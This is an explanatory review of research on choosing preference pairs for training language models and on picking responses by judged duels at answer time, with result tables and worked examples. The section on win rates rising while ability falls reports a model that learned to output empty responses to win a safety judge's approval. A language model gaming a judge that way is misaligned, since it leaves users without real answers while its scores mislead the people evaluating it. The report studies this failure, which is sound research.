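### Infomax with a nine-billion-parameter model

The Gemma system that Asghari and colleagues built at Google DeepMind in 2026 uses infomax to choose each duel from a pool of sixteen responses. Its simulated rater is a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human choices. The learner works through 64 prompts at a time, so 20,000 duels take about 310 rounds.

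SEA with DPO trains the language model directly on the winner and loser of each duel. Asghari and colleagues instead use the rater's answers to update the reward model, whose scores then determine how to change the language model. They use a version of REINFORCE, a standard method that makes a response more likely if its signal is positive and less likely if the signal is negative, in proportion to the signal's size.

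The language model can learn from responses that no rater has compared, though this takes more computation. After training on a batch of duels, it writes 16 responses to each of 64 new prompts. For each prompt, the learner pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest and the second-highest with the second-lowest, then uses each pair in both orders to update the language model.

Asghari and colleagues found they had to prevent "tanking", their term for a collapse in performance that often happens during this kind of training. To do this, they add a small positive number, an "affirmative nudge", to every signal. In an invented example, a nudge of 0.05 would turn signals of 0.30 and −0.30 into 0.35 and −0.25, making the push towards the better response slightly stronger than the push away from the worse one.

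Asghari and colleagues illustrate the result with a problem that asks how far a person walked at 10 km/h, given that they would have gone 20 km farther in the same time at 14 km/h. The model trained by the conventional method set up the right equations, with $d$ as the distance walked, but then subtracted $d$ from $\tfrac{7}{5}d$ and got $\tfrac{3}{5}d$ instead of $\tfrac{2}{5}d$. This gave 33.33 km, and the model answered that none of the options was correct. The model trained with infomax calculated that the extra 4 km/h takes five hours to add up to 20 km, so the person walked 50 km. The example was chosen to show an improvement, so it doesn't indicate how often the training corrects such errors.

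### How much of the saving comes from choosing pairs

The Gemma system used fewer than 20,000 duels, compared with more than 200,000 for conventional offline training. The choice of pairs accounts for only part of this tenfold reduction, because the system also updates both models throughout, while offline training collects all its duels before it changes the language model.

Two intermediate methods help separate these effects. Periodic training updates the models at intervals, and plain online training updates them after every batch but has no uncertainty estimates. Asghari and colleagues report that both did much better than offline training. The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review of the experiment, notes that neither matched the infomax version. Updating online therefore accounts for part of the tenfold saving, and the infomax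 version improves on it further.

Even that further improvement may not come entirely from infomax. The reward models in the other methods end in a single linear layer, while in the infomax version, the single estimate that trains the language model comes from a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units each. A more flexible reward model could give the language model better training signals even if the learner compared the same pairs as before. Running plain online training with the larger network would show how much the network contributes.

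SEA's saving of two to five times is measured against passive online training, so it excludes the benefit of updating online. If choosing pairs gave the same saving with Gemma, updating online would account for the remaining factor of two to five in a tenfold saving. This estimate is at most a rough guide, because the systems differ considerably and part of SEA's saving comes from its extra labels.

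### Where the thousandfold figure comes from

The thousandfold saving that Asghari and colleagues project for a million duels comes from extending the fitted curves, $1 - 0.5(n/a)^{-b}$, and it depends heavily on the fit. If $n_1$ is the number of duels for infomax and $n_2$ the number for offline training, the fitted win rates are equal when

$$n_2 = a_2\left(\frac{n_1}{a_1}\right)^{b_1/b_2}.$$

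The saving, $n_2/n_1$, therefore grows as $n_1$ to the power $b_1/b_2 - 1$. Going from a tenfold saving at 20,000 duels to a thousandfold saving at a million implies that $b_1/b_2$ is about 2.18. Slightly different fits would give quite different projections, even with the same tenfold saving at 20,000 duels:

| Ratio of exponents, $b_1/b_2$ | Projected saving at a million duels |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 10 times |
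| 1.80 | 230 times |
| 2.00 | 500 times |
| 2.18 | 1,000 times |

An error of less than a fifth in the ratio of exponents would reduce the projected saving by more than three-quarters.

The Weekly Salt considers the measured tenfold saving solid within the simulator but is more cautious about the projection. It notes that the study used a single simulated rater and no new human labels, so the trend might not hold with real annotators, other prompts or stronger language models.

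### From double Thompson Sampling to infomax

Three of the developers of the Gemma system had warned in 2024 that infomax can waste duels on poor responses. Asghari and colleagues don't explain why they still chose infomax over double TS, and they didn't test double TS in the new system.

Their earlier objection may matter less in the new system. Best-of-100 needs a reward model that is accurate about the best few responses. The updates to the Gemma model also use the lowest and second-lowest scores in each pool, so errors in scoring poor responses can now train the language model incorrectly, and a duel that reduces those errors is no longer wasted.

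Training the language model also stops it from writing many of its poor responses. Suppose 10% of its responses have some obvious fault. Then 81% of pools of sixteen contain at least one such response, so infomax can often select one. If training reduces the share to 0.5%, only 8% of pools contain one. With a fixed language model, the share would stay at 10% however much the learner had learned about the fault.

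Infomax may also work better when the duels are separate from the language model's training pairs. In SEA, a duel between two poor summaries trains the language model to prefer one of them. The Gemma system can use such a duel to improve its reward model, then train the language model on a high-scoring and a low-scoring response. A rule that selects informative but mediocre pairs should therefore do less harm in the Gemma system than in SEA.

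These are only possible reasons for the change. The comparison by Liu and colleagues is the closest available test, but it supports infomax over double TS only indirectly, because its pure-exploration rule uses a different variance. Asghari and colleagues also did not test the rule that produced the best language model in that comparison, Thompson sampling with the most uncertain rival. Running all three rules on Gemma, with the same reward model and the same updates to the language model, would show whether infomax is the best choice for the larger system or only better than choosing pairs without uncertainty estimates.

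## Tests against random and high-contrast pairing, scored on benchmarks

In most of the experiments so far, the same simulated rater judged the duels and scored the trained system. A system can earn higher scores from that rater without getting better at mathematics or at following instructions, so standard benchmarks provide an independent check. In a comparison of nine pairing rules on these benchmarks, double TS did worse than pairing responses at random.

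### Nine rules and a pool from thirty models

Melikidze and colleagues presented their system, ActiveUltraFeedback, at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They had 30 open models write one response each to about 60,000 prompts. For each prompt, a rule picked two of the 30 responses for a judge model, Qwen 3 with 235 billion parameters, to compare. Five of the rules relied on an ensemble of 20 small networks: infomax, double TS, MaxMinLCB, and the two high-contrast rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, which look for one good response and one bad one. The other four served as simple baselines:

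- Random pairing takes any two responses.
- The UltraFeedback rule, from an earlier data set of that name, has the judge score four random responses and pairs the best with one of the others.
- MaxMin has the judge score all 30 responses and pairs the best with the worst.
- DeltaQwen doesn't use the judge. It always prefers the response from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters to the one from its sibling with 0.6 billion.

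The judge had to make fine distinctions, especially for double TS, which often pairs responses of similar quality. Its score was therefore the average of the digits 1 to 5, weighted by the probability it gave each, so 60% on "4" and 40% on "5" counted as 4.4. When the judge reasoned before scoring, it put all its probability on a single digit for 88% of the prompts, which produced many ties, and its agreement with existing preference labels fell from 76.7% to 73.5%.

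Two separate copies of Tulu 3, a language model with eight billion parameters, were trained on each rule's pairs. One was trained with DPO to write better responses, and the other was trained as a reward model. The DPO copy was tested on GSM8K (school mathematics), IFEval (following instructions), TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) and AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares its responses with those of a fixed baseline. The reward model was tested on RewardBench 2.

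### Double TS against random pairs

Before this training, the language model averaged 0.506 on its four tests, and the reward model's starting score was 0.290. The pairs from each rule raised or lowered the scores by these amounts:

| Rule | Reward model | Average of the four | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaQwen | +0.100 | +0.137 | +0.316 | +0.130 | +0.047 | +0.055 |
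| DRTS | +0.312 | +0.127 | +0.259 | +0.143 | +0.050 | +0.055 |
| DeltaUCB | +0.339 | +0.120 | +0.281 | +0.137 | +0.025 | +0.040 |
| MaxMin | +0.318 | +0.111 | +0.289 | +0.150 | −0.016 | +0.022 |
| Random | +0.278 | +0.046 | +0.077 | +0.056 | +0.028 | +0.024 |
| UltraFeedback | +0.287 | +0.036 | +0.072 | +0.039 | −0.001 | +0.037 |
| Double TS | +0.224 | +0.023 | +0.037 | +0.013 | +0.034 | +0.011 |
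| Infomax | +0.297 | +0.016 | +0.020 | +0.018 | +0.019 | +0.011 |
| MaxMinLCB | +0.230 | +0.016 | +0.027 | +0.006 | +0.017 | +0.015 |

Double TS improved the language model half as much as random pairs did, and its reward model was better only than DeltaQwen's. Both shortfalls against random are larger than the differences that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant, 0.008 for the average of the four tests and 0.02 for the reward model. They repeated the experiment with three other collections of prompts, and double TS never came out ahead:

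| Prompts | Language model, random | Language model, double TS | Reward model, random | Reward model, double TS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (60,000) | +0.046 | +0.023 | +0.278 | +0.224 |
| Skywork (80,000) | +0.033 | +0.012 | +0.223 | +0.219 |
| Both combined (140,000) | +0.041 | +0.013 | +0.269 | +0.247 |
| Tulu 3 (272,000) | +0.052 | +0.017 | +0.360 | +0.243 |

Infomax was no better than double TS at improving the language model, but it produced a better reward model on all four collections.

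Double TS lost even though the comparison, if anything, favoured it and the other rules that use an ensemble. For each of these rules, Melikidze and colleagues searched a grid of 12 settings and kept the one that led to the best benchmark scores. Random pairing had no such settings to tune.

Part of the high-contrast rules' lead may be due to it. Over five repeated runs, the reward model's average gain was 0.277 with DRTS and 0.282 with DeltaUCB, about the same as the 0.278 from a single run with random pairs. The lead in training the language model is better supported, since the repeated runs still averaged gains of 0.114 and 0.101, more than twice the gain from random pairs.

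The result is also only indirect evidence about the double TS used in the earlier experiments, because that version drew a particle for the whole pool rather than a separate score for each response.

### Why a large difference in quality helps

Both responses in a double TS pair were excellent. The judge's scores for them differed by 0.27 points on average, compared with 0.96 for random pairs and 2.78 for DRTS.

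*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea behind the high-contrast rules, that a language model learns from the difference between two responses, using a deliberately trivial goal, the number of bold headings in a response. A small Llama model wrote 5.9 headings on average. Training it to imitate responses with three headings reduced this to 4.4. But training it with DPO to prefer three headings to two raised the number to 81, far more than in either example, and the model turned almost every word into a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the number to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged at 6.1, so the model had learned the direction of the difference.

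The same effect occurs, though it is smaller, when the responses differ in real quality. Geng and colleagues trained the eight-billion-parameter Tulu 3 to prefer responses from a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to those from one with 1.5 billion. Its average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, although the better of the two Qwen models averaged 57.5. Tulu's original preference data, which relied on much larger models and GPT-4o as the judge, had raised the average to 63.0.

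They also built 21 data sets from seven Qwen models of different sizes, with each data set always pairing the same two models. Benchmark scores rose with the quality gap between the two models' responses until it reached about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Double TS, MaxMinLCB and infomax all had average gaps below 0.55 in ActiveUltraFeedback, and they were the three worst rules for training the language model. The two studies used different judges, so the threshold may not apply exactly to ActiveUltraFeedback.

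Training on pairs of strong responses can even make a model worse. Geng and colleagues paired responses from the largest Qwen model, which has 72 billion parameters, with responses from the 32- or 14-billion one. Training on these pairs left Tulu worse than before and less likely to write either response. They suspect that making both responses less likely is especially harmful when both are much better than anything the model usually writes, because the model then learns to avoid good behaviour. Double TS ran a similar risk, since it mostly paired responses from large, recent models and used them to train a much smaller one.

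Geng and colleagues proved a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, where a model assigns inputs to one of two classes according to a weighted sum. A student model learns to prefer one teacher's labels to those of a weaker teacher. Let $\alpha$ measure how closely a model's weights align with the correct ones, from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect. With a suitable amount of training, the student improves if

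$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) - \text{noise} > 0,$$

where $\alpha_0$ belongs to the student, $\alpha_c$ to the better teacher and $\alpha_r$ to the weaker one. The noise is large if the difference between the teachers happens to point towards the student's own errors. Such a coincidence is rare when there are many weights.

Suppose the student is right 80% of the time and the teachers 67% and 60%, which corresponds to alignments of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. The first term is then 0.072. With 10,000 weights and unrelated errors, the noise is typically about 0.006 in either direction, so the student almost certainly improves, even though both teachers are less accurate. If the weaker teacher is right 66% of the time instead, the first term falls to 0.007, barely larger than the noise, and about one in nine such pairs of teachers would fail the condition.

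The size of the gap doesn't fully explain how good the trained model is. Random pairs had an average gap of 0.96, well above the point where Geng and colleagues saw scores level off, yet DRTS trained a much better language model. This is possibly because many random pairs were close despite the high average. Random pairing often matches two good models or two bad ones, while the data sets with a fixed pair of models always match the same stronger model with the same weaker one.

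Reward models benefit from different training data. Melikidze and colleagues attribute DeltaQwen's weak reward model to a lack of variety, since its pairs always compare responses from the same two models. Random pairs cover every kind of response in the pool, which may be why they produce good reward models. The pairs from double TS contain few bad responses, so a reward model trained on them has few examples from which to learn to recognise one.

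### What "one-sixth of the data" refers to

Melikidze and colleagues report that their high-contrast rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, match or beat earlier methods with as little as one-sixth of the data. With DPO as the training method, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB produced better language models than 60,000 pairs chosen by random pairing, the UltraFeedback rule, infomax, double TS or MaxMinLCB.

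So the saving is not measured against the strongest baselines. DeltaQwen scored slightly higher than DRTS without any judged pairs, though its lead came entirely from AlpacaEval 2. For reward models, the high-contrast rules needed about 40,000 pairs, one-third fewer, to match a full data set collected without active selection.

The figure also counts only judged pairs. Ten thousand pairs from DRTS require 300,000 responses, because each pair is chosen from a pool of 30. Sixty thousand random pairs require only 120,000, because the two models can be chosen before either writes a response. The high-contrast rules are therefore cheaper only if judging a pair costs much more than writing a response.

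A smaller pool would reduce the cost, but it has to contain both good and bad responses. Melikidze and colleagues ran DRTS with four different pools and measured the average gain on the four language-model tests:

| Models in the pool | Average gain |
|---|---|
| All 30 | +0.112 |
| The 15 largest | +0.017 |
| The 15 smallest | +0.073 |
| The 5 largest and 5 smallest | +0.090 |

When the pool contained only large models, DRTS did no better than double TS had done with the full pool. A rule that selects contrasting responses can't help much if every response is good.

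### An entropy-and-margin rule against random pairs

*Random Is Hard to Beat* describes experiments in which each pool came from one language model that kept learning from its own responses. The researchers trained four models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, using DPO on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a weak and fairly old reward model, to GPT-5.

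They compared random pairing with one active rule, a variant of APL. They didn't test double TS or any other rule that uses an ensemble. The active rule works in three steps:

1. The language model writes several responses to each prompt.
2. The rule keeps the prompts with the highest entropy, which it estimates as the average of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ over the responses.
3. From those prompts, it selects the pairs with the largest difference in implicit reward, which is how much more likely training has made one response than the other.

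Neither criterion measures epistemic uncertainty. Entropy is high when a prompt allows many different answers, as a request for a poem does, even if the learner can already predict which poems raters prefer. A large difference in implicit reward means that the model already predicts with high confidence which response is better. The last step is closer to the high-contrast rules than to infomax, but it doesn't account for the possibility that this prediction is wrong.

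Random pairing had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of model, judge and prompt type, and the active rule had the higher rate in the other 10. Many of the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. With the GPT-5 judges, which were probably the most reliable, random pairing was ahead in all six combinations.

The active rule was also much slower than random pairing, taking 181 seconds instead of 9 for each cycle of collecting comparisons and updating the model. Part of the extra time went into generating and scoring a pool of candidates, which double TS would also have to do. The delay matters when a reward model labels each batch immediately, but much less when an expert needs an hour to label it.

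### Win rates that rise while ability falls

The researchers also tracked each model's average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, and found that accuracy could fall while the win rate rose. In one run with Gemma-2B and Beaver, a reward model trained to judge safety, responses initially averaged 206 characters. After 500 training steps, every sampled response was empty, yet the win rate was above 70%. A safety judge may well prefer an empty response because it is harmless. In another case, with DeBERTa as the judge, a Llama model was asked what naphthalene does and responded with a remark about whether an election was rigged.

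The active rule helped on harmlessness prompts, where random pairing reduced Gemma-2B's benchmark accuracy by an average of 9.6 percentage points with Beaver and 12.4 points with DeBERTa. With the active rule, accuracy rose by 0.1 points with Beaver and fell by 0.4 points with DeBERTa. *Random Is Hard to Beat* therefore suggests that active selection may stabilize fragile training even if it doesn't make it more efficient.

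The evidence for this is thin because each average comes from only three runs. The averages and standard deviations for Gemma-2B with Beaver are what one would expect if one of the three runs had collapsed. Average losses exceeded nine points in six of the 27 combinations with random pairing and in three with the active rule. In one of those three, a Llama model trained on instruction-following prompts with DeBERTa, random pairing had caused no loss.

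A similar split between win rate and ability appears in ActiveUltraFeedback, and it changes how double TS compares with random pairing. Three of the four language-model tests check for correct answers or behaviour, but AlpacaEval 2 is a win rate. Besides DPO, Melikidze and colleagues trained models with IPO, which aims for a fixed preference margin, and with SimPO, which corrects for the length of each response. Separating AlpacaEval 2 from the average of the other three tests gives:

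| Training loss | Rule | Average of the other three | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Random | +0.036 | +0.077 |
| DPO | Double TS | +0.019 | +0.037 |
| DPO | DRTS | +0.083 | +0.259 |
| IPO | Random | +0.027 | +0.415 |
| IPO | Double TS | +0.012 | +0.480 |
| IPO | DRTS | +0.064 | +0.441 |
| SimPO | Random | +0.057 | +0.496 |
| SimPO | Double TS | −0.041 | +0.536 |
| SimPO | DRTS | +0.070 | +0.514 |

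With IPO and SimPO, double TS had the highest win rate of these three rules, although its lead was only one or two times the usual variation between runs. On the other tests it came last every time, and with SimPO its model got worse at both mathematics and following instructions. A researcher who measured only win rates could have concluded that double TS was the best of the three.

### Why some studies find large gains and others find none

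*Random Is Hard to Beat* attributes its negative result mainly to the strength of modern language models. According to this explanation, the models already have most of the knowledge they need, so training only has to adjust their style, and almost any pairs of their own responses are good enough for that.

Results with older models are consistent with this. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, choose all their pairs before collecting any labels. They proved that the trained model's shortfall from the best achievable one is governed by

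$$\frac{1}{n}\operatorname{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{-1}\big),$$

where $n$ is the number of labels, $\Sigma_D$ describes how well the chosen pairs cover each direction in which the model's weights could be wrong, and $I$ describes how much an error in each direction would change what the model writes.

Suppose a model has two weights, errors in the first matter four times as much, and each comparison gives information about only one of them. Dividing the labels equally gives a trace of $4/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 10$. Giving the first weight two-thirds of the labels lowers the trace to $6 + 3 = 9$, so the same accuracy requires 10% fewer labels.

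Han and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2-large, a model from 2019, and on Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters. It beat arbitrary pairing on both. A sentiment classifier scored the GPT-2 responses, and GPT-4.1 judged which Pythia responses were better. Han and colleagues ran no benchmarks of general ability.

But model strength can't be the whole explanation. The Gemma model that Asghari and colleagues trained with infomax has nine billion parameters, more than any model in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, and it gained the most from careful selection. In the SEA experiments, APL's advantage over random pairs nearly disappeared as the models grew, while SEA's own rule stayed ahead at every size. This suggests that the rule matters more than the model's strength. *Random Is Hard to Beat* provides good evidence against the entropy-and-margin rule it tested, but little evidence about rules that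 use an ensemble.

The make-up of the response pool also explains part of the disagreement. DRTS gained a lot from a pool that mixed very weak and very strong models, but little from a pool of only strong models. Each pool in *Random Is Hard to Beat* came from a single model, so it probably had less contrast.

The pool also affects how hard random pairing is to beat. In the 2024 experiments with a frozen language model, where double TS won easily, the random baseline compared two responses from the same model. In ActiveUltraFeedback, it compared responses from models of very different sizes, so even random pairs had a large quality gap. Han and colleagues found a related effect in artificial problems, where choosing pairs uniformly from the candidates did much better than choosing them according to the language model's probabilities, which mostly paired the most probable responses with each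 other.

However, pool diversity doesn't explain infomax's success with Gemma, because all sixteen responses in each of those pools came from one model. Asghari and colleagues did use a wider range of prompts, with 200,000 on subjects from coding to science, compared with 10,000 per setting in *Random Is Hard to Beat*. They also made the responses more varied by sampling each token from the five most likely, whereas their baseline always used the most likely token.

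A more important difference is probably how the duels train the language model. In ActiveUltraFeedback, DPO trained it directly on the chosen pairs, so a pair had to include a response worth imitating as well as be informative about preferences. Infomax's pairs produced a good reward model but were poor training data for the language model, because even the preferred responses were mediocre. In the Gemma system, the duels trained a reward model, whose scores then guided the language model's training. Only a quarter of the language model's training pairs were the compared pairs themselves, and the reward model's scores determined the rest. Infomax therefore mainly had to choose pairs that would train a good reward model, which it also did well in ActiveUltraFeedback. Asghari and colleagues also tried training without a reward model, but could not make it competitive.

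This would also explain why double TS did well in 2024 and badly here. In 2024 the language model was frozen, and the reward model trained on double TS's duels between strong responses only had to choose among strong responses, which is what best-of-100 tested. ActiveUltraFeedback used the same kind of duel to train a language model to write, and tested its reward models on a general benchmark.

The choice of measure may make some gains look larger than they are, but it can't explain the whole disagreement, because the entropy-and-margin rule failed to beat random pairing even on win rate. The largest reported saving, the tenfold gain in Asghari and colleagues' paper, remains uncertain because they measured it only as a win rate, using the same simulated rater that had judged the duels, and reported no scores on standard benchmarks.

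## Experiments on choosing a response at the time of use

A system can also use all its comparisons on a single prompt. A language model writes many responses to a hard question, a judge compares them until one appears to be the best, and the user sees only that response. The system doesn't have to learn anything that applies to other prompts.

This returns to the setting of the original Double Thompson Sampling, where the pool of responses stays the same from one duel to the next. The system can compare the same two responses repeatedly, so a record of wins is useful again. It can also work without a reward model, so it no longer matters if an embedding misses a detail such as an invented court case. However, the record starts empty for every new prompt.

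The rater usually has to be a language model, because no user would judge 100 duels to get one reply. The user never sees the losing responses, so the goal is to identify the best response while limiting the judge's computation and the user's wait.

### Scoring each response once

Duels are worth running only if they beat best-of-N with a judge's scores. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested best-of-N on medical and scientific questions in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*. A fixed language model wrote 4, 8, 20 or 40 responses, one of two judge models chose the best, and a larger model graded the choice. The chosen response beat a single ordinary response in all 32 settings, by an average of 7.8 points with 4 responses and 17.2 points with 40. The average quality of the responses hardly changed with pool size, so the gain came from selection.

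For each question, these judges had a list of criteria for a good answer, which the grader also used. Ordinary prompts don't come with such a list.

Scoring 40 responses takes 40 judgments, while comparing every pair takes 780. Duels can still be worth the extra judgments if the judge compares responses better than it scores them. Wu and colleagues used double TS to choose among instructions for a language model. They had judges pick from the same 50 instructions by scoring and by duels, and duels led to the better instruction in seven of eight combinations of task and judge.

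### How many duels sixteen responses need

Sixteen responses form 120 pairs, but a knockout tournament, in which the loser of each duel drops out, takes only 15 duels: eight in the first round, then four, two and one. If the judge never made mistakes, these would be enough to find the best response.

Now suppose that the best response has a reward 1.0 higher than the other fifteen, which are all equally good, and that the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model. The best response wins each duel 73% of the time, so it survives four rounds with a probability of only $0.73^4$, or about 29%. Repeating the duels in each match and advancing the response that wins more of them improves its chances:

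| Method | Duels | Chance of returning the best response |
|---|---|---|
| Knockout, one duel per match | 15 | 29% |
| Knockout, three duels per match | 45 | 46% |
| Knockout, eight duels per match, ties broken at random | 120 | 69% |
| Every pair once, most wins | 120 | About 55% |

With the same 120 duels, the knockout does better than comparing every pair once. Most of the 120 pairs match two inferior responses, while the knockout drops a response after it loses a match. These figures assume that every repetition provides new evidence. Repeating a duel doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake each time.

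A fixed number of repetitions wastes duels on easy matches. The knockout that Wang and Ding build on instead repeats a duel until one side is clearly ahead. After $n$ duels, a match ends if the share of wins differs from 1/2 by more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log\big(2n(n+1)/\delta\big)}{2n}},$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error. With $\delta = 0.1$, a response that wins 73% of its duels needs about 118 of them to win the match. If the reward gap is only 0.1, the match takes about 18,000 duels. In their simulations, the total cost doubled with the number of options, as their theory predicts, but it also grew about 4.6-fold each time the smallest gap between any two options was halved.

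If the best option is known to beat every other by some minimum margin, the learner can cap the length of each match to avoid long matches between nearly tied losers. If the best response wins at least 73% of its duels, the cap is 35 duels per match with $\delta = 0.1$. If the two best responses were nearly equal, a user would also lose little from getting the wrong one, so even this guarantee is stricter than most uses require.

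Algorithms that rely on confidence bounds can also need more comparisons than a small budget allows. *PARWiS* (2026), a paper on finding a winner with very few comparisons, describes RUCB as less suitable for this purpose because it needs many comparisons to converge.

### Knockouts with several judges per match

*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) makes each match more reliable by having several judges compare the same two responses on different aspects, such as logic or use of domain knowledge. Each judge sees the pair in both orders, and if its two verdicts conflict, its vote is random. The response with more votes advances.

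In one example, the task is to count the ways of arranging the numbers 1 to 7 around a circle so that no two neighbours have a product above 20. One solution gives 8 and the other gives the correct answer, 56. The first fixes the position of the 7 and doesn't count the seven rotations of each arrangement. Four of the five judges preferred the correct solution, and the fifth, which checked units, had no preference.

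A tournament among eight responses takes 70 judge calls if five judges compare each matched pair in both orders. Comparing all 28 possible pairs this way would take 280. Having the same five judges approve or reject each response separately takes 40.

Guan and Du tested the method on competition mathematics, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions and two chess tasks, with responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-8B. In 14 of 15 combinations of model and task, it did better than taking the most common answer, using a reward model, or counting separate approvals. A knockout with one general-purpose judge and the same budget also did worse, so both the comparisons and the variety of questions helped. They report that a strong response is rarely eliminated early in practice.

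### Using every comparison

*Joint Consistency* (Yao, Gastpar and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition problem whose correct answer is 254. Six solutions gave five different answers, and the most common, 128, was wrong. When a judge scored the solutions separately, it gave another wrong answer a perfect 1.0 and the correct one 0.1. In a knockout tournament, 254 lost to 128 in the second round because the judge gave it a 40% chance of being the better answer.

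Their own method found the correct answer by combining the results of all the comparisons, which prevents one unfavourable comparison from eliminating an answer. For each pair of solutions, the judge estimates the probability that the first is better. The method favours answers whose solutions do well against the whole pool, and penalises an answer if its solutions get very different results.

To avoid comparing every pair, Yao and colleagues sample a few solutions for each distinct answer and compare only the most common answers. The four most common answers form six pairs, however many solutions the pool contains. On difficult problems, this improved accuracy by more than 20% over a vote weighted by scores given to each solution separately. The shortcut works for mathematics because many solutions end in the same number, whereas essays would have no common answers to group them by.

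Judging may also cost less than you would expect from the number of comparisons, because a judge reads two long solutions but writes only a short verdict. On one service that Yao and colleagues cite, text the model writes costs about 4.6 times as much as text it reads.

### Duel-Evolve

A knockout fixes its bracket in advance, while an adaptive method decides after each batch of duels which responses to compare next. *Duel-Evolve* uses double TS for this and also adds new responses to the pool. The same language model writes the candidates and judges them. After an initial batch, each round, or generation, has five steps:

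1. Estimate every candidate's reward from all the duels so far.
2. Draw a plausible reward for each candidate and pair those that rank highest.
3. Have the model judge each pair in both orders, and record a result only if the two verdicts agree.
4. Choose promising candidates as "parents", again with random draws, and include some recent ones that are still uncertain.
5. Show the model the parents with their estimated rewards and ask it for better candidates.

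At the end, the system returns the candidate with the highest estimated reward.

The first step fits a Bradley–Terry model in which each candidate $i$ has its own reward $\theta_i$. The estimates maximise

$$\sum_{(i,j)} \log\sigma(\theta_i-\theta_j) \;-\; \frac{1}{2\sigma_0^2}\sum_i \theta_i^2,$$

where the first sum covers all duels, with $i$ the winner and $j$ the loser. The second term expresses a prior belief that rewards are close to zero, give or take $\sigma_0$. This model gets more out of each duel than a separate record for every pair would. If A has beaten B and B has beaten C, A's estimated reward is higher than C's even if the two have never met.

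Duel-Evolve estimates uncertainty with a simplified Laplace approximation that treats the candidates' rewards as independent. Suppose that $\sigma_0 = 1$ and that A and B have been compared only with each other, in 100 evenly split duels. The simplified calculation gives each reward a standard deviation of 0.20, while the full calculation gives 0.71 because these duels provide no information about how A or B compares with the rest of the pool. The simplified version can therefore be overconfident about candidates that have been compared with few others. This could matter because Duel-Evolve stops considering a candidate when its upper confidence bound falls below the highest lower bound.

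The first test used 150 multiple-choice questions from MathBench, 50 each at middle-school, high-school and college level. For each question, a Gemma 3 model with four billion parameters wrote 12 new candidates per generation for 150 generations, up to about 1,800 in total. The second test used 99 programming problems from LiveCodeBench and a Gemma 3 model with 27 billion parameters. For each problem, the model wrote 40 candidates per generation for 200 generations, up to about 8,000 in total, though the system discarded duplicates.

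On MathBench, Duel-Evolve's accuracy rose from 57% to 90% in the first ten generations and reached 94% by the 64th. The best alternative, Feedback Descent, scored over 20 points lower. It repeatedly writes a new candidate and keeps it only if it beats the current favourite. On LiveCodeBench, Duel-Evolve solved 37.4% of the problems, over 12 points more than Feedback Descent or GEPA, a method that improves the instructions given to the model. The coding judge also saw how each program performed on a few public tests, so it did not rely on its own opinion alone.

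Best-of-N is the most useful comparison because it used the same judge and Bradley–Terry model but chose from a single batch of responses, without generating new ones from the leaders. It did well on the programming problems but was far behind on MathBench. MathBench questions have only four options, so even a modest pool probably contains the correct letter most of the time. The new candidates may therefore have helped more by supporting the right answer with arguments good enough to win duels than by introducing it. Some of the improvement may also come from the much greater computation that repeated writing and judging require.

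These results provide little evidence about double TS itself, because the experiments did not replace it with random pairs, a knockout or any other selection rule while keeping the rest of the system the same. A simpler rule might have reached the same accuracy, perhaps with more duels.

### Double TS with a fixed set of instructions

Wu and colleagues did compare selection rules, though their options were instructions and not responses. In tests of their Prompt Duel Optimizer, they gave each rule the same number of judge calls and scored the instruction that was leading after 15 rounds on a five-point scale. The averages over four question-answering tasks were:

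| Rule | Average score |
|---|---|
| Double TS | 4.41 |
| Self-Sparring | 4.41 |
| RMED | 4.37 |
| RUCB | 4.34 |
| MergeRUCB | 4.34 |
| Random pairs | 4.31 |

Self-Sparring also chooses options with random draws. Wu and colleagues suggest that such rules do well with few duels and a noisy judge because they keep testing several promising options. When duels are limited, rules based on confidence bounds may use too many of them to distinguish nearly equal options.

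The differences are small and may not carry over to responses. A repeated duel between two instructions can use a new question each time, which provides new evidence, whereas repeating a duel between two responses shows the judge exactly the same texts.

### Ten duels for one user

When the best response depends on personal taste, the user has to be the rater. In *Bridging Exploration and Persona*, Mao, Lu and colleagues (2026) use 400 candidate personas for each user, which are descriptions of the user's traits and style written from that user's history. The style of a response depends on which persona the language model receives. For each request, the user compares ten pairs of responses, and the system then answers using the persona that seems best.

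Their method, ID-TAP, puts two personas into each duel. The first, the champion, has the highest reward according to a neural network that learns from all of the user's requests. The second, the challenger, is the persona $p$ with the lowest value of

$$\frac{\hat\Delta(p)^2}{g(p)}.$$

Here $\hat\Delta(p)$ is the predicted reward gap between the champion and $p$, and $g(p)$ is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the ranking. To calculate $g(p)$, ID-TAP refits a small Bradley–Terry model for each possible result of the duel. A challenger with a gap of 0.2 and an information gain of 0.01 has a ratio of 4. One with a gap of 0.4 and a gain of 0.08 has a ratio of 2, so ID-TAP chooses it despite its lower predicted reward. But a challenger with a predicted gap of exactly zero always has the lowest possible ratio, even if the duel would barely reduce uncertainty about the ranking.

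The personas stay the same across requests, but the best one can change, so this setting lies between a fixed set of options and a new pool for every prompt. ID-TAP therefore starts each request with some of the evidence from similar earlier requests, up to the equivalent of one request's duels.

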